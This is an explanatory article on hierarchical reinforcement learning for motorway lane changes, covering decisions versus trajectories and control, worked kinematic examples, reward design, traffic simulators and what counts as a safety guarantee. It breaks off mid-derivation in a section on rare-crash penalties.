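# Learned lane-change decisions, vehicle control and the limits of safety guarantees in hierarchical reinforcement learning

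## Decisions, trajectories and control commands

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers use it, mostly in simulation, to train software that drives a car on a motorway. In a common design, a neural network receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and returns one of three manoeuvres: change left, change right or keep lane. A rule that maps an observed situation to an action is called a policy. Here the policy's output is a high-level decision, which a steering motor cannot act on directly. Other software must first work out a trajectory, which is the car's position and speed over time, and then the low-level control, which is the steering and acceleration commands sent to the car many times a second. Because many trajectories are compatible with the same decision, the decision alone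 cannot guarantee that the car will avoid a collision.

### Three levels of driving

The usual division of the driving task comes from Edmund Donges, who in 1982 distinguished navigation, guidance and stabilisation. Navigation sets the route, guidance covers the manoeuvres along it in traffic, and stabilisation keeps the car on course and at its speed. Ulbrich, Reschka and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles*, note a similar scheme in a 1971 lecture by Michon, and built the software of an automated car in Braunschweig around these levels. Other writers call the levels strategic, tactical and operational, as *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) does.

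The lane-change decision belongs to guidance, where Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) place it in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*. Their reason for learning it is that guidance methods are not yet mature enough for unrestricted traffic, whereas route planners are already commercial products and engineers understand vehicle control well.

It is less clear where guidance ends. In the Braunschweig design, the guidance level passes a target pose (the position, orientation and speed the car should reach) to the stabilisation level, which plans the trajectory. *Multi-lane Cruising Using Hierarchical Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaee, Yadmellat et al., 2021) instead describes a separate motion planner between the module that decides "switch to the left lane" and the controller that operates the steering wheel, throttle and brake.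 The term "transfer mechanism" covers everything between the decision and the control commands, however a design divides the work.

### One overtaking manoeuvre

Suppose the car under control, which researchers call the ego vehicle, is driving in the right-hand lane at 25 m/s (90 km/h). A truck is 40 m ahead, doing 20 m/s. In the left lane another car is 60 m behind, doing 30 m/s. The lanes are 3.5 m wide, and the policy's output is "change left". (The numbers are invented, but ordinary.)

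A full overtake takes several such decisions, because the car must move out, pass the truck and move back in. It may also need to change speed beforehand. *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learned controller that slowed down and then made two lane changes to get past a slower vehicle.

"Change left" says nothing about how long the move should take or how fast the car should go meanwhile, so a planner must fill in both. Let it choose five seconds and a steady acceleration of 1 m/s², which brings the ego vehicle to 30 m/s. The position along the road after $t$ seconds is then $25t + 0.5t^2$ metres, or 137.5 m at the end. For the sideways movement planners often use a polynomial of degree five. It has six coefficients, and the sideways position, speed and acceleration at the start and at the end supply six conditions,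 which is exactly enough to determine the curve. If the car has no sideways speed or acceleration at either end, the result is

$$y(t) = w\left[10\left(\frac{t}{D}\right)^3 - 15\left(\frac{t}{D}\right)^4 + 6\left(\frac{t}{D}\right)^5\right]$$

where $w$ is the lane width and $D$ the duration. With $w = 3.5$ m and $D = 5$ s, the car is halfway across after 2.5 s, drifting left at 1.3 m/s, and its sideways acceleration never exceeds about 0.8 m/s². Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, fitted curves of this family to lane changes by real drivers on German motorways.

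The controller has to produce this motion. If tyre slip is ignored, a car with 2.7 m between its axles needs a front-wheel angle of at most about 0.2 degrees, first to the left and then to the right. In practice, the controller keeps comparing the planned motion with the measured motion and corrects the difference.

*Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain much like this one. Once a second, a network picks a lane and a distance ahead, and the software draws a fifth-degree curve to that point. Ten times a second, another network outputs a steering angle between −30 and +30 degrees and an acceleration between −3 and +3 m/s². The curve relates sideways position to distance along the road, so it is a path that becomes a trajectory only once the acceleration commands fix the timing.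 At these rates, which are typical of such studies, our five-second lane change involves five decisions and fifty pairs of commands.

A later decision can therefore cancel a lane change that is already under way. In the system of Rezaee and colleagues, the decision module can revise its choice at every time step. In one simulated run it briefly withdrew a lane change, and the car started back towards its old lane. Without that interruption, the manoeuvre would have taken around 8 s at 13.9 m/s. In the design of Ulbrich and colleagues, if the stabilisation level cannot find a collision-free trajectory, it reports this up to the guidance level, which can then plan something else.

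The decision "change left" can stand for quite different physical events in different papers. Makantasis and colleagues let their policy choose one action a second, assume a car can complete a lane change within that second, and take the mechanism that carries it out as given. But moving 3.5 m sideways in one second, with no sideways speed at the start or end, takes a sideways acceleration of at least 14 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025) errs in the other direction and discards any scenario that leaves less than 6.5 s for a required lane change.

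### How the policy learns

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the description of the situation that the policy receives. Jin and colleagues' state consists of the ego vehicle's lane, position, heading and speed, and the relative positions, headings and speeds of up to six neighbours. In our example it would include a truck 40 m ahead and a car 60 m behind, with both gaps closing at 5 m/s. Makantasis and colleagues divide the surrounding road into one-metre tiles across three lanes and feed the network 480 numbers. An *action* is one of the options the policy can choose. After each action the program receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and the next state.

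What the program tries to maximise is the sum of rewards over time, with later ones counting for less. Farazi, Ahamed and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Transportation Research*, define this sum, the discounted return. With $r_1$ for the next reward, $r_2$ for the one after it and so on, it is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Makantasis and colleagues set it to 0.995 per one-second step, so a reward one minute away keeps about three quarters of its weight.

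The *action-value function* $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Write $Q^*$ for the best achievable value. It obeys the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ ranges over the actions available there. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best thing to do next. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the states that may follow, since the other drivers can react in more than one way.

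Suppose that keeping the lane gives a reward of −1 now and leads to a state with value −20, stuck behind the truck, while changing left gives a reward of −2 now and leads to a state with value −10. Then $Q$ is −1 + 0.995 × (−20) = −20.9 for keeping the lane and −2 + 0.995 × (−10) = −11.95 for changing left. The policy changes left, although keeping the lane gives a higher reward over the next second.

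Q-learning starts from arbitrary guesses of these values and, after every step, moves $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The program sometimes picks an action at random, because it can't learn the value of actions it never tries. When there are too many states to manage in a table, a neural network called a deep Q-network estimates the values instead.

The designer defines good driving through the reward, which usually combines a term for speed, a term for comfort and a penalty for collisions. Makantasis and colleagues penalise the squared difference from a desired speed (weight 0.5), closeness to a vehicle in the same lane (weight 1), and changes of speed and lane (0.01 each), and add a penalty of 20 for a collision. With speeds in metres per second, driving 7 m/s too slowly for one second incurs a penalty of 24.5, which is more than the fixed collision penalty,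 though the closeness term grows steeply as the gap shrinks.

Some rewards have no explicit collision term. Rezaee and colleagues give their decision module 1 point for driving above a threshold speed and −5 for each change to the left. A crash reduces the module's total only because it ends the run, so the module can earn no more points.

### Why a few manoeuvres instead of steering

A flat policy, which outputs steering and acceleration directly, has a much larger space to search. Even with only ten steering angles and ten accelerations to choose from, it has 100 pairs at each step and $10^{100}$ possible sequences over the fifty steps of our lane change. Choosing five times among the seven actions of Makantasis and colleagues (two lane changes, two strengths each of accelerating and braking, and carrying on as before) gives 16,807 sequences. No algorithm tries every sequence, but a policy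 that chooses among these seven actions has far less to explore. The useful steering angles are also tiny, 0.2 degrees in a range of 60.

When a vehicle crashes at the fiftieth command, it is also hard to tell which earlier command caused the crash. *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* gives this difficulty, known as credit assignment, as its reason for having the learner choose discrete manoeuvres while a separate pilot carries them out.

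Steering also tends to be rougher when a network outputs it directly. In a simulator test by Jin and colleagues, a flat policy steered by 0.086 radians (about 5 degrees) on average, compared with 0.022 for a policy that chose manoeuvres and left the steering to a conventional controller. This difference does not show which policy would have fewer collisions.

A short list of manoeuvres is also easy to filter. Makantasis and colleagues use action masking, in which, before the policy chooses, a rule removes lane changes that would lead to an immediate collision. Masking speeds up learning, since the program need not crash repeatedly to discover that these actions are bad, and it makes the policy easier to debug. It is also a simple safety check, because the rule sits outside the learned policy and can block an unsafe action. The behaviour is also easier for people to read, because an engineer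 going through a log finds "change left" at a given second instead of the column of steering angles a flat policy would have left.

One objection to a conventional controller is that it limits what the car can learn to do. Jin and colleagues argue that it may respond poorly when traffic changes or drift from the decision it is meant to carry out, so they train both levels. Rezaee and colleagues argue that learning is better used for decisions and planning, because engineers already have good controllers and learned ones may oscillate on a real car with imperfect sensors.

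### Simulators and stock traffic models

Most of the experiments use one of two open-source traffic simulators, SUMO or highway-env. SUMO moves every vehicle individually but has no detailed model of how a car responds to its steering and brakes. Rezaee and colleagues trained in SUMO and then tested in Webots, a robot simulator with more realistic vehicle physics. Highway-env is smaller, simulates motorway traffic and was made for reinforcement learning.

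The other cars need rules too. A frequent choice for speed is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle in front and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

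$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $s^*$ is the driver's desired gap. In *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008) suggest that a normal driver has a desired speed $v_0$ of 120 km/h, a time gap $T$ of 1.5 s, a standstill distance $s_0$ of 2 m, a maximum acceleration $a$ of 1.4 m/s² and a comfortable braking rate $b$ of 2 m/s². An IDM car in the ego vehicle's place, 40 m behind the truck, would brake at about 4.2 m/s². On an empty lane it would accelerate at just under 1 m/s².

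MOBIL is a lane-change rule built on a car-following model. It permits a change only if the new follower would not have to brake harder than a set limit, about 4 m/s² in Kesting and colleagues, and it favours the change if it improves the affected cars' accelerations on balance. In our example, the ego vehicle's own acceleration would improve by about 5 m/s². SUMO users often choose the Krauss model instead of the IDM for car-following, as Makantasis and colleagues did.

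These models are better suited to studying traffic flow than accidents. Their simulated drivers are designed to be rational and avoid collisions, and Kesting and colleagues warn that the crashes that do occur in such simulations, because of unstable models or for kinematic reasons, have no explanatory or predictive power. A simulator's collision rate depends on how readily the surrounding cars brake.

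Recorded traffic is a partial remedy. The highD dataset of Krajewski and colleagues contains 16.5 hours of drone video from six sites near Cologne, with the paths of 110,000 vehicles and 5,600 complete lane changes. The drones flew only by day, in sunny and windless weather. They filmed stretches of about 420 m, and half of the vehicles stayed in view for less than 14 seconds.

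## Why one lane-change decision fits both safe and unsafe trajectories

In their survey of reinforcement learning in transport, Farazi and colleagues write that high-level decision-making alone "cannot guarantee a collision-free trajectory without a transfer mechanism" through which low-level control can carry out the decision. In their example, the policy can decide to move into the left lane, but something else has to work out how far to turn the wheels. They say this is why several research groups have combined decision and control in a hierarchy of learned policies. The quoted sentence appears almost unchanged in the journal version, *Deep reinforcement learning in transportation research* (2021).

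Strictly read, the sentence means that a car needs a transfer mechanism to have a guarantee, but it does not follow that the mechanism is enough to provide one. The remark about hierarchies makes it easy to assume that the mechanism is enough, but the study that Farazi and colleagues cite does not support that conclusion.

### The study behind the claim

That study is *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, a preliminary paper that Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos released in May 2019, two months before their longer one. Its policy has the same seven actions and one-second steps, and the researchers again assume that the vehicle carries out the chosen action.

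Farazi and colleagues classify the learning method as a double deep Q-network. An ordinary deep Q-network updates its estimates with the highest value it assigns to any next action, which makes the estimates too high. Suppose two actions both have a true value of −10, and the network estimates them at −8 and −12. The errors cancel on average, but the maximum is −8. A double network uses one set of weights to choose the next action and another to value it, so a single error is less likely to inflate the estimate. This reduces the bias but does not remove the errors. If the network still overvalues moving into a tight gap, the car will move into it.

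The researchers compared the policy with SUMO's simulated human drivers and with an optimal policy that they computed by dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of actions by working backwards from the end of the planning period. Unlike dynamic programming, the learned policy needs no model of how the traffic will move, which the researchers present as its advantage.

In SUMO, the learned policy collided in 2 to 4 of every 100 runs. In the comparison where it collided in 2 of 100 runs, the dynamic-programming planner chose from the same seven actions and never collided. So the available actions were probably adequate for that traffic, and the learned policy chose badly among them. Poor steering cannot have caused the collisions, because the researchers assumed that the car carries out every manoeuvre. They conclude that the policy needs a low-level mechanism that acts safely, which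 requires much more than turning a lane into a steering angle.

In the longer paper, Makantasis and colleagues ran the policy with and without a set of hand-written safety rules. Without the rules, it again collided in 2 to 4 runs per 100. With them, it did not collide in 100 runs, though that is too few runs to rule out a true rate of 2 per cent. The version without the rules still had the mask against immediate collisions, so its collisions must have taken longer to develop. For example, the car may have closed in on a slower vehicle or moved in front of a faster one.

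One of the rules addresses the second case by forbidding a lane change when the vehicle behind in the target lane is faster than the ego vehicle. The rule applies only to the decision, so it blocks the change whatever trajectory the car might have taken.

Farazi and colleagues make two claims in one sentence. They say that a decision is incomplete because "change left" does not specify a trajectory, and by citing this study they add that a learned decision can be wrong. A planner can supply the missing trajectory, but it will carry out bad decisions too, and a safety rule that can block those does not determine how the car should carry out a good one. The 2019 experiments are evidence that learned decisions fail, but not that decisions are incomplete, because the researchers never varied the execution.

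### Six ways to change left

The case for incompleteness rests on an argument:

1. A lane-change decision names a lane. It does not give the car's position at each moment.
2. In some traffic, many trajectories would carry out the same decision, and some of them end in a collision while others do not.
3. Nothing in the decision selects one of these trajectories.

If all three statements are true, the decision alone cannot guarantee that the car avoids a collision. The word "some" in the second statement matters because the argument applies only to traffic between two extremes. Any sensible way of changing lanes is safe when the left lane is empty for several hundred metres ahead and behind, and every way is unsafe when another car is right alongside.

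The ego vehicle is again doing 25 m/s, with a truck 40 m ahead at 20 m/s. The nearest car in the left lane is now 40 m behind the ego vehicle and doing 33 m/s (about 120 km/h). The lanes are 3.75 m wide, and gaps are measured from bumper to bumper. The initial assumption is that the driver of the car behind does not brake. The figures below are simple kinematic calculations for this example, not measurements from a published test.

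| How the ego vehicle carries out "change left" | Gap to the car behind at the end of the change | Closing speed at that moment | Peak sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s at constant speed | 0 m | 8 m/s | 0.87 m/s² |
| 3 s at constant speed | 16 m | 8 m/s | 2.4 m/s² |
| 5 s, accelerating at 1 m/s² throughout | 12.5 m | 3 m/s | 0.87 m/s² |
| 5 s, accelerating at 2 m/s² for the first 4 s | 24 m | 0 m/s | 0.87 m/s² |
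| 5 s, braking at 2 m/s² for the first 2.5 s | collision after 3.6 s | 13 m/s | 0.87 m/s² |
| 8.14 s at constant speed | collision after 5 s | 8 m/s | 0.33 m/s² |

At constant speed the gap shrinks by 8 m every second, so a five-second lane change uses up all 40 m and the cars touch just as the ego vehicle settles into its new lane. A three-second change leaves 16 m, but the cars will still touch two seconds later unless one of them changes speed. If the driver behind brakes at once, a steady 2 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. If the driver takes a second to react, only 8 m remain and the required braking rises to 4 m/s².

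Accelerating at 2 m/s² brings the ego vehicle to 33 m/s after four seconds. In that time the gap to the vehicle behind shrinks by 16 m, and it then stays at 24 m. This is the only one of the six trajectories in which the driver behind does not have to react, although the following distance is only 0.7 s. With half the acceleration, the ego vehicle reaches its new lane with a gap of 12.5 m and is still 3 m/s slower than the vehicle behind.

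A car could realistically brake in the middle of a lane change. Farazi and colleagues found that most lane-change studies let the policy choose only the lane and leave the speed to a rule-based model. Suppose this model makes the ego vehicle follow the truck until it has left the truck's lane. While changing lanes, the ego vehicle slows towards 20 m/s just as a faster car comes up behind it in the lane it is entering. The two cars collide even though every component worked as its designer intended.

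The 8.14 s change comes from *Adaptive Evolutionary Framework for Safe, Efficient, and Cooperative Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (2025), which illustrates a smooth lane change of that length. Its sideways acceleration is by far the lowest of the six. In this traffic, however, the car behind arrives after five seconds, when the ego vehicle has moved 2.65 m to the left and is mostly in the new lane.

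A planner also cannot safely choose the speed first and the sideways movement afterwards. If the ego vehicle follows the 8.14 s curve with the acceleration of 2 m/s² that worked earlier, its front draws level with the back of the truck after 4.3 s, when it has moved only 2.08 m sideways. A car 1.8 m wide and a truck 2.5 m wide need at least 2.15 m between their centre lines, so the ego vehicle clips the truck.

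### What the planner has to add

The lane-change decision contributes little to the planner's calculation. *Safe and Efficient Lane-Changing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) finds the fifth-degree curve by solving a set of linear equations, which require the sideways distance and the duration of the manoeuvre as inputs. "Change left" supplies only the distance. In the corresponding formula of the 2025 paper with the 8.14 s example, left and right differ only by a plus or minus sign.

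*Lane Change Trajectory Planning for Personalized Driving Comfort and Mobility Efficiency* (2026) uses a cubic curve that relates sideways position to distance along the road. The curve's coefficients depend on its end point. The lane-change decision fixes the end point's sideways coordinate but leaves open the forward coordinate, which affects both the peak sideways acceleration and the duration. An older report on automated motorways, *Vehicle Lane Change Maneuver In Automated Highway Systems*, considers four types of desired trajectory for the same manoeuvre and three controllers for following them.

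A designer could let the policy choose more than a lane. The upper network of Jin and colleagues, for instance, also picks a distance ahead, but that does not determine when the vehicle gets there. Suppose the network picks a point 125 m ahead in the left lane. At a constant 25 m/s, the ego vehicle arrives after 5 s, by which time the car behind has caught up. If the ego vehicle instead accelerates at 2 m/s² until it reaches 33 m/s, it follows the same path but arrives after 4.3 s, with the car behind still 24 m away.

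If the policy chose the speed at every moment as well as the lane, it would be choosing a trajectory, so one decision would no longer fit both safe and unsafe trajectories. Because that choice would still be learned, the policy could still choose the wrong trajectory.

Many planners therefore judge safety after the decision, once there is a trajectory to check. *Safe and Efficient Lane-Changing for Autonomous Vehicles* includes a check on time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In the example, this starts at five seconds. The paper's lane-change model keeps the speed along the road constant, so a planner limited to this model would never find the accelerating trajectory and might reject a lane change that the car could make.

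### How quickly a car can move sideways

Shortening the manoeuvre protects the gap, but tyres limit how far this can go. With $w$ for the lane width and $D$ for the duration, as before, and $\tau = t/D$ for the fraction of the manoeuvre completed, differentiating the fifth-degree curve twice gives the sideways acceleration,

$$\ddot y = \frac{w}{D^2}\left(60\tau - 180\tau^2 + 120\tau^3\right)$$

The expression in brackets reaches its maximum of $10/\sqrt{3}$, or about 5.77, when 21 per cent of the time has passed. It is equally large in the opposite direction at 79 per cent, when the car is straightening up. The peak sideways acceleration is therefore

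$$a_{\max} \approx 5.77\,\frac{w}{D^2}$$

With 3.75 m lanes, the peak lateral acceleration is 0.87 m/s² for a five-second lane change and 2.4 m/s² for a three-second one. It is inversely proportional to the square of the duration, so a one-second change needs 21.7 m/s². Ordinary tyres on a dry road can provide only about 8 or 9 m/s².

Perhaps the curve is to blame and a better one would fit into a second. The third-degree curve does not help. At constant speed its peak is $6w/D^2$, slightly higher, and the car would need all of that acceleration at the very first instant, which no real steering system can provide. The lowest possible peak comes from accelerating sideways at a constant rate for half the time and then decelerating at the same rate. Each half covers $w/2 = \tfrac{1}{2}a(D/2)^2$, so

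$$a = \frac{4w}{D^2}$$

For the one-second lane change that Makantasis and colleagues assume, the lowest possible peak sideways acceleration is 15 m/s² if the car starts and ends with no sideways speed. That is well beyond ordinary tyre grip.

At a lateral acceleration of 8 m/s², a lane change along the fifth-degree curve takes at least 1.6 s, and the theoretical optimum is about 1.4 s. On a wet road with half that grip, the curve takes 2.3 s. *Development and Validation of an Optimized Emergency Lane-Change Trajectory* (1998) treats the limiting case more carefully, computing an ideal path from the lane width, the friction between tyre and road, and either the speed or the distance available. A lane-change policy usually bases its decision on positions and speeds, not on friction.

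A simulator can hide the differences between these trajectories. According to SUMO's *SublaneModel* documentation, vehicles change lanes instantly by default. A reply by Jakob (2019) on the simulator's mailing list shows that this was already the default in February 2019, three months before the first of the two papers. Users can instead set a duration, which makes vehicles move sideways at a constant speed, or switch on a more detailed model in which a vehicle can occupy two lanes at once and has limited sideways acceleration.

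The lane-change duration used in training affects what a policy can learn. In the example, an instant change preserves the whole 40 m gap, and a one-second change leaves 32 m. From 32 m, the driver behind can avoid a collision by braking at 1 m/s². After a three-second change, the driver must brake at 2 m/s², and after a five-second change there is no gap left. A policy trained only with instant or one-second changes will be rewarded for using gaps that a real car cannot use.

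### Training with a fixed controller

One objection is that a finished car always has a controller, which selects a trajectory. If the car uses the same controller in training and on the road, and that controller always carries out "change left" in the same way, then the decision stands for one planned trajectory in any given situation. Q-learning then estimates the value of changing left with this particular controller, including any crashes that result. The policy can therefore learn which decisions work without representing trajectories.

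This is a good reason to train the policy together with its controller. If the controller takes five seconds to change lanes at constant speed, the policy would experience crashes when it accepted the 40 m gap in the example, and could learn to wait. If the controller accelerates at 2 m/s², the policy could learn to go. Both decisions would be right in the same traffic, so any safety is a property of the policy and controller together, not of the decision "change left" alone.

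A lane-change decision stays safe only as long as the controller performs as it did in training. Accelerating a 1.5-tonne car at 2 m/s² takes about 100 kW at 33 m/s, not counting air resistance. With a trailer or a full load, the same controller may command 2 m/s² and the car may reach only half of that. The ego vehicle then needs eight seconds to match the speed of the car behind, and the gap shrinks to 8 m, about a quarter of a second of driving. The policy receives the same positions and speeds at the moment of decision with or without the extra load.

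Engineers could add load and road grip to the policy's inputs and train it with many values of both. That would help, but a fixed controller determines only what the ego vehicle plans to do. Other drivers may still act differently in the same situation. The action value averages over their behavior, so it can be high even if one attempt in a thousand ends in a crash.

### Revising the decision every second

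Those drivers are a reason to reconsider the decision often, as a policy that chooses once a second does. Two seconds into the five-second change at constant speed, the ego vehicle has moved only 1.2 m sideways, its side is barely over the line, and the car behind is still 24 m away. If that car shows no sign of braking, the policy can return to the right-hand lane. Frequent revision removes some of the collisions in the table.

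Even the best of the six manoeuvres, accelerating at 2 m/s² while moving from the right-hand lane to the middle one, can end in a collision when there is a third car. Suppose the motorway has three lanes and the third car is in the far-left lane, doing 30 m/s, with its front 8 m behind the ego vehicle's front. One second into the manoeuvre, its driver, having seen the same gap, begins a four-second change into the middle lane. Neither driver reacts to the other. Because the ego vehicle is gaining speed, the two cars stay almost side by side, and they touch after about 3.4 s.

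When the ego vehicle set off, the gap was free and the trajectory was safe with respect to the truck and the car behind. At the two-second decision, the third car had drifted 0.4 m from the middle of its lane. Software that tracks sideways speed might detect a lane change. A policy that receives only each car's current lane would have no information about the drift.

At the three-second decision, the third car is halfway across, and the sides of the two cars are 1.3 m apart and closing at 3 m/s. The ego vehicle is 2.56 m from the centre of its old lane, so most of it is in the middle lane. If the software assigns a car to a lane by the position of its centre, "keep lane" now means completing the manoeuvre, which leads to the collision. The policy would have to choose "change right" to avoid it.

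A correct decision to change right does not guarantee safety, because the outcome also depends on the trajectory. To stay clear of the third car, the ego vehicle must immediately accelerate to the right at about 3.7 m/s², more than four times the peak lateral acceleration of the planned lane change. A planner that responds to every "change right" with a gentle five-second curve will not produce this acceleration, because the curve's lateral acceleration starts at zero and builds up gradually.

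After three seconds the ego vehicle is doing 31 m/s and the truck is 16 m ahead, so returning to the right-hand lane also requires braking at about 3.8 m/s². The tyres have to supply a combined lateral and braking acceleration of about 5.3 m/s². Good tyres can do this on a dry road, but worn ones on a wet road may not.

Choosing again therefore helps only while a safe manoeuvre remains, and a policy that picks lanes cannot ensure that one does. Before the ego vehicle crossed the line, the system would have had to check that the vehicle could still get back behind the truck if another vehicle took the gap. That fallback manoeuvre is also a trajectory, which needs enough time, space and grip.

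This kind of accident was unlikely in the 2019 simulations. Makantasis and colleagues restricted the lane changes of the surrounding human-driven cars, and a lane change was over within a second, which left little time for a third car to intervene. Most likely, few or none of their 2 to 4 collisions per 100 runs were of this kind.

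## What a safety guarantee is, and why reward training does not provide one

Writers on automated driving use "guarantee" for at least four claims of very different strength, and an ordinary traffic queue is enough to distinguish them. Suppose the ego vehicle has stopped in the right-hand lane, 2 m behind the truck, with a barrier on one side and a car on the other. A driver looking at a phone hits it from behind at 15 m/s. No steering, braking or motor command could have prevented this, since moving forward 2 m would have delayed the impact by only about an eighth of a second.

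### Four claims under one name

The strongest guarantee is that the car will never be in a collision. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. They reject this standard because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it, and a rule against ever being in that position would keep the car in the garage.

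A more modest claim is that no collision will happen while certain assumptions hold, for example that every driver behind keeps a sufficient distance and brakes in time. The crash in the queue does not refute this, because the driver with the phone broke the assumption. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a rigorous proof of such a claim, constructed with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, for cars that obey the rules of the 2017 paper. The proof covers only motion along the road, not lane changes. How useful a proof is also depends on how often its assumptions hold. Makantasis and colleagues assume that vehicles on a motorway never stop suddenly, which leaves out the tail of a traffic jam.

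Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer to guarantee that the car will never be to blame for an accident. They assign blame according to the cars' positions and speeds when the situation became dangerous. If one car was already following the other, the rear car is to blame, so the ego vehicle in the queue is not. If one car cut in at an unsafe distance, both are to blame, unless one was clearly nearer the centre of the lane and was not moving sideways noticeably faster than the other.

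A car that meets this standard can still crash. When the ego vehicle and the third car moved into the same middle lane in the earlier example, the ego vehicle was about 0.7 m from the lane's centre at the moment of contact and drifting at 1.0 m/s. The other car was 1.1 m away and drifting at 1.6 m/s. With suitable thresholds, the ego vehicle would not be blamed for the collision. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) contains a theorem that whoever follows the prescribed policy will not be held responsible. It also notes that once the model includes reaction delays, the moment that decides the blame can differ between the two cars. If every road user could guarantee never to be at fault, there would be no accidents, since each accident has at least one party to blame, but human drivers give no such guarantee.

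The remaining claim is a limit on how often collisions happen, and it counts the crash in the queue like any other. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) expresses safety with two small numbers, ε and δ. Usually, such a pair means that the probability of failure is at most ε, and that the method that produced this limit is wrong with probability at most δ. The paper labels whole trajectories as safe or unsafe because some faults, such as too high an average speed over a stretch of road, cannot be seen in any single state.

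A safety guarantee in the strict sense is a proof that a stated kind of collision cannot happen as long as the stated assumptions hold. The claim about assumptions and the claim about blame can both meet this standard. A limit on the probability of a collision does not, because the collision could still happen on the next trip.

### States with a way out

A proof of this kind covers the whole future, and no computer can check every way traffic might develop over the next ten minutes. The usual solution is to find a set of states that the car never has to leave. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a set forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it from then on. For a driving guarantee, the set must contain no collisions. From every state in the set, the car must also have at least one available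 action that keeps it there, whatever other road users do within the assumptions.

Take the ego vehicle at 25 m/s behind the truck at 20 m/s, and assume that neither can brake harder than 6 m/s². If both start braking fully at the same moment, the gap shrinks by

$$\frac{25^2 - 20^2}{2 \times 6} = 18.75 \text{ m}$$

before they come to rest. With a gap of only 10 m, they touch after two seconds. So a state can be free of collisions and still lie outside the set, because the collision no longer depends on anything the ego vehicle does.

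At 40 m the car can still avoid a collision, but some actions would make that impossible. Suppose the policy chooses "keep lane", the car holds its speed for one second, and the truck brakes fully during that second. The gap falls to 32 m and the truck slows to 14 m/s. The car now needs a gap of 35.75 m to stop behind the truck. If the car had braked at 1 m/s² during that second, the gap would be 32.5 m and it would need 31.7 m. Both actions keep the car in its lane, but only the second keeps it in the set.

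Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this idea in a proof by induction. At each step the car may choose any command that leaves a safe distance at the next step, even if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can. If no such command exists, the car brakes fully. A safe distance is one from which full braking avoids a collision, so a car that begins at a safe distance never hits the vehicle in front. Their formula for the distance also allows for a response time. For traffic in several lanes, the fallback manoeuvre is to brake fully while straightening up in the lane. The car only has to check its next command, because it can still use the fallback at the following step. A learned policy may propose the commands as long as the check runs every time.

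Safety rules can prevent many collisions without guaranteeing safety. Makantasis and colleagues use a rule that computes a minimum time gap to the vehicle ahead from the difference in speed, assuming that vehicle keeps its speed. The minimum is zero when the speeds are equal, so the rule permits the ego vehicle to follow 10 m behind a truck when both travel at 20 m/s. If the truck then brakes at 6 m/s², after one second the gap is 7 m and the ego vehicle is 6 m/s faster. It would need a 17 m gap to stop in time if it braked as hard as the truck. Their result therefore depends on the assumption that nobody stops suddenly.

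Engineers often describe the set by a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. If every command satisfies

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, then $h$ can shrink towards zero but never cross it. If commands that satisfy the condition always exist, $h$ is a control barrier function. Software that replaces any other command with the nearest one that satisfies the condition is a safety filter.

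### How an average hides a rare crash

Reinforcement learning has no such condition. It looks for the policy with the highest average return, and a rare crash barely changes that average. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, worked out what it would take for a rare crash to have a larger effect.

Suppose a completed overtake earns a reward of 1, staying behind the truck earns 0 and a crash carries a penalty of $r$. A cautious policy completes 80 per cent of its overtakes and never crashes, so its average reward is 0.80. A bolder policy completes 95 per cent and crashes once in 10,000 attempts. If $r$ is 20, its average is about 0.948, and training will favour it. The cautious policy has the higher average only when $r$ exceeds 1,500, which is the 0.15 difference in completion rates divided by the crash probability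 of 0.0001. In general, if the other rewards are of order 1 and the crash probability is $p$, the penalty has to be of order $1/p$ to matter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask for a penalty much larger than $1/p$, to be sure that it matters.

A large penalty creates a new difficulty. Lemma 3 of the 2016 paper concerns a return $R$ that equals $-r$ with probability $p$ and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. Its variance satisfies

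$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \ge pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \approx pr^2$$

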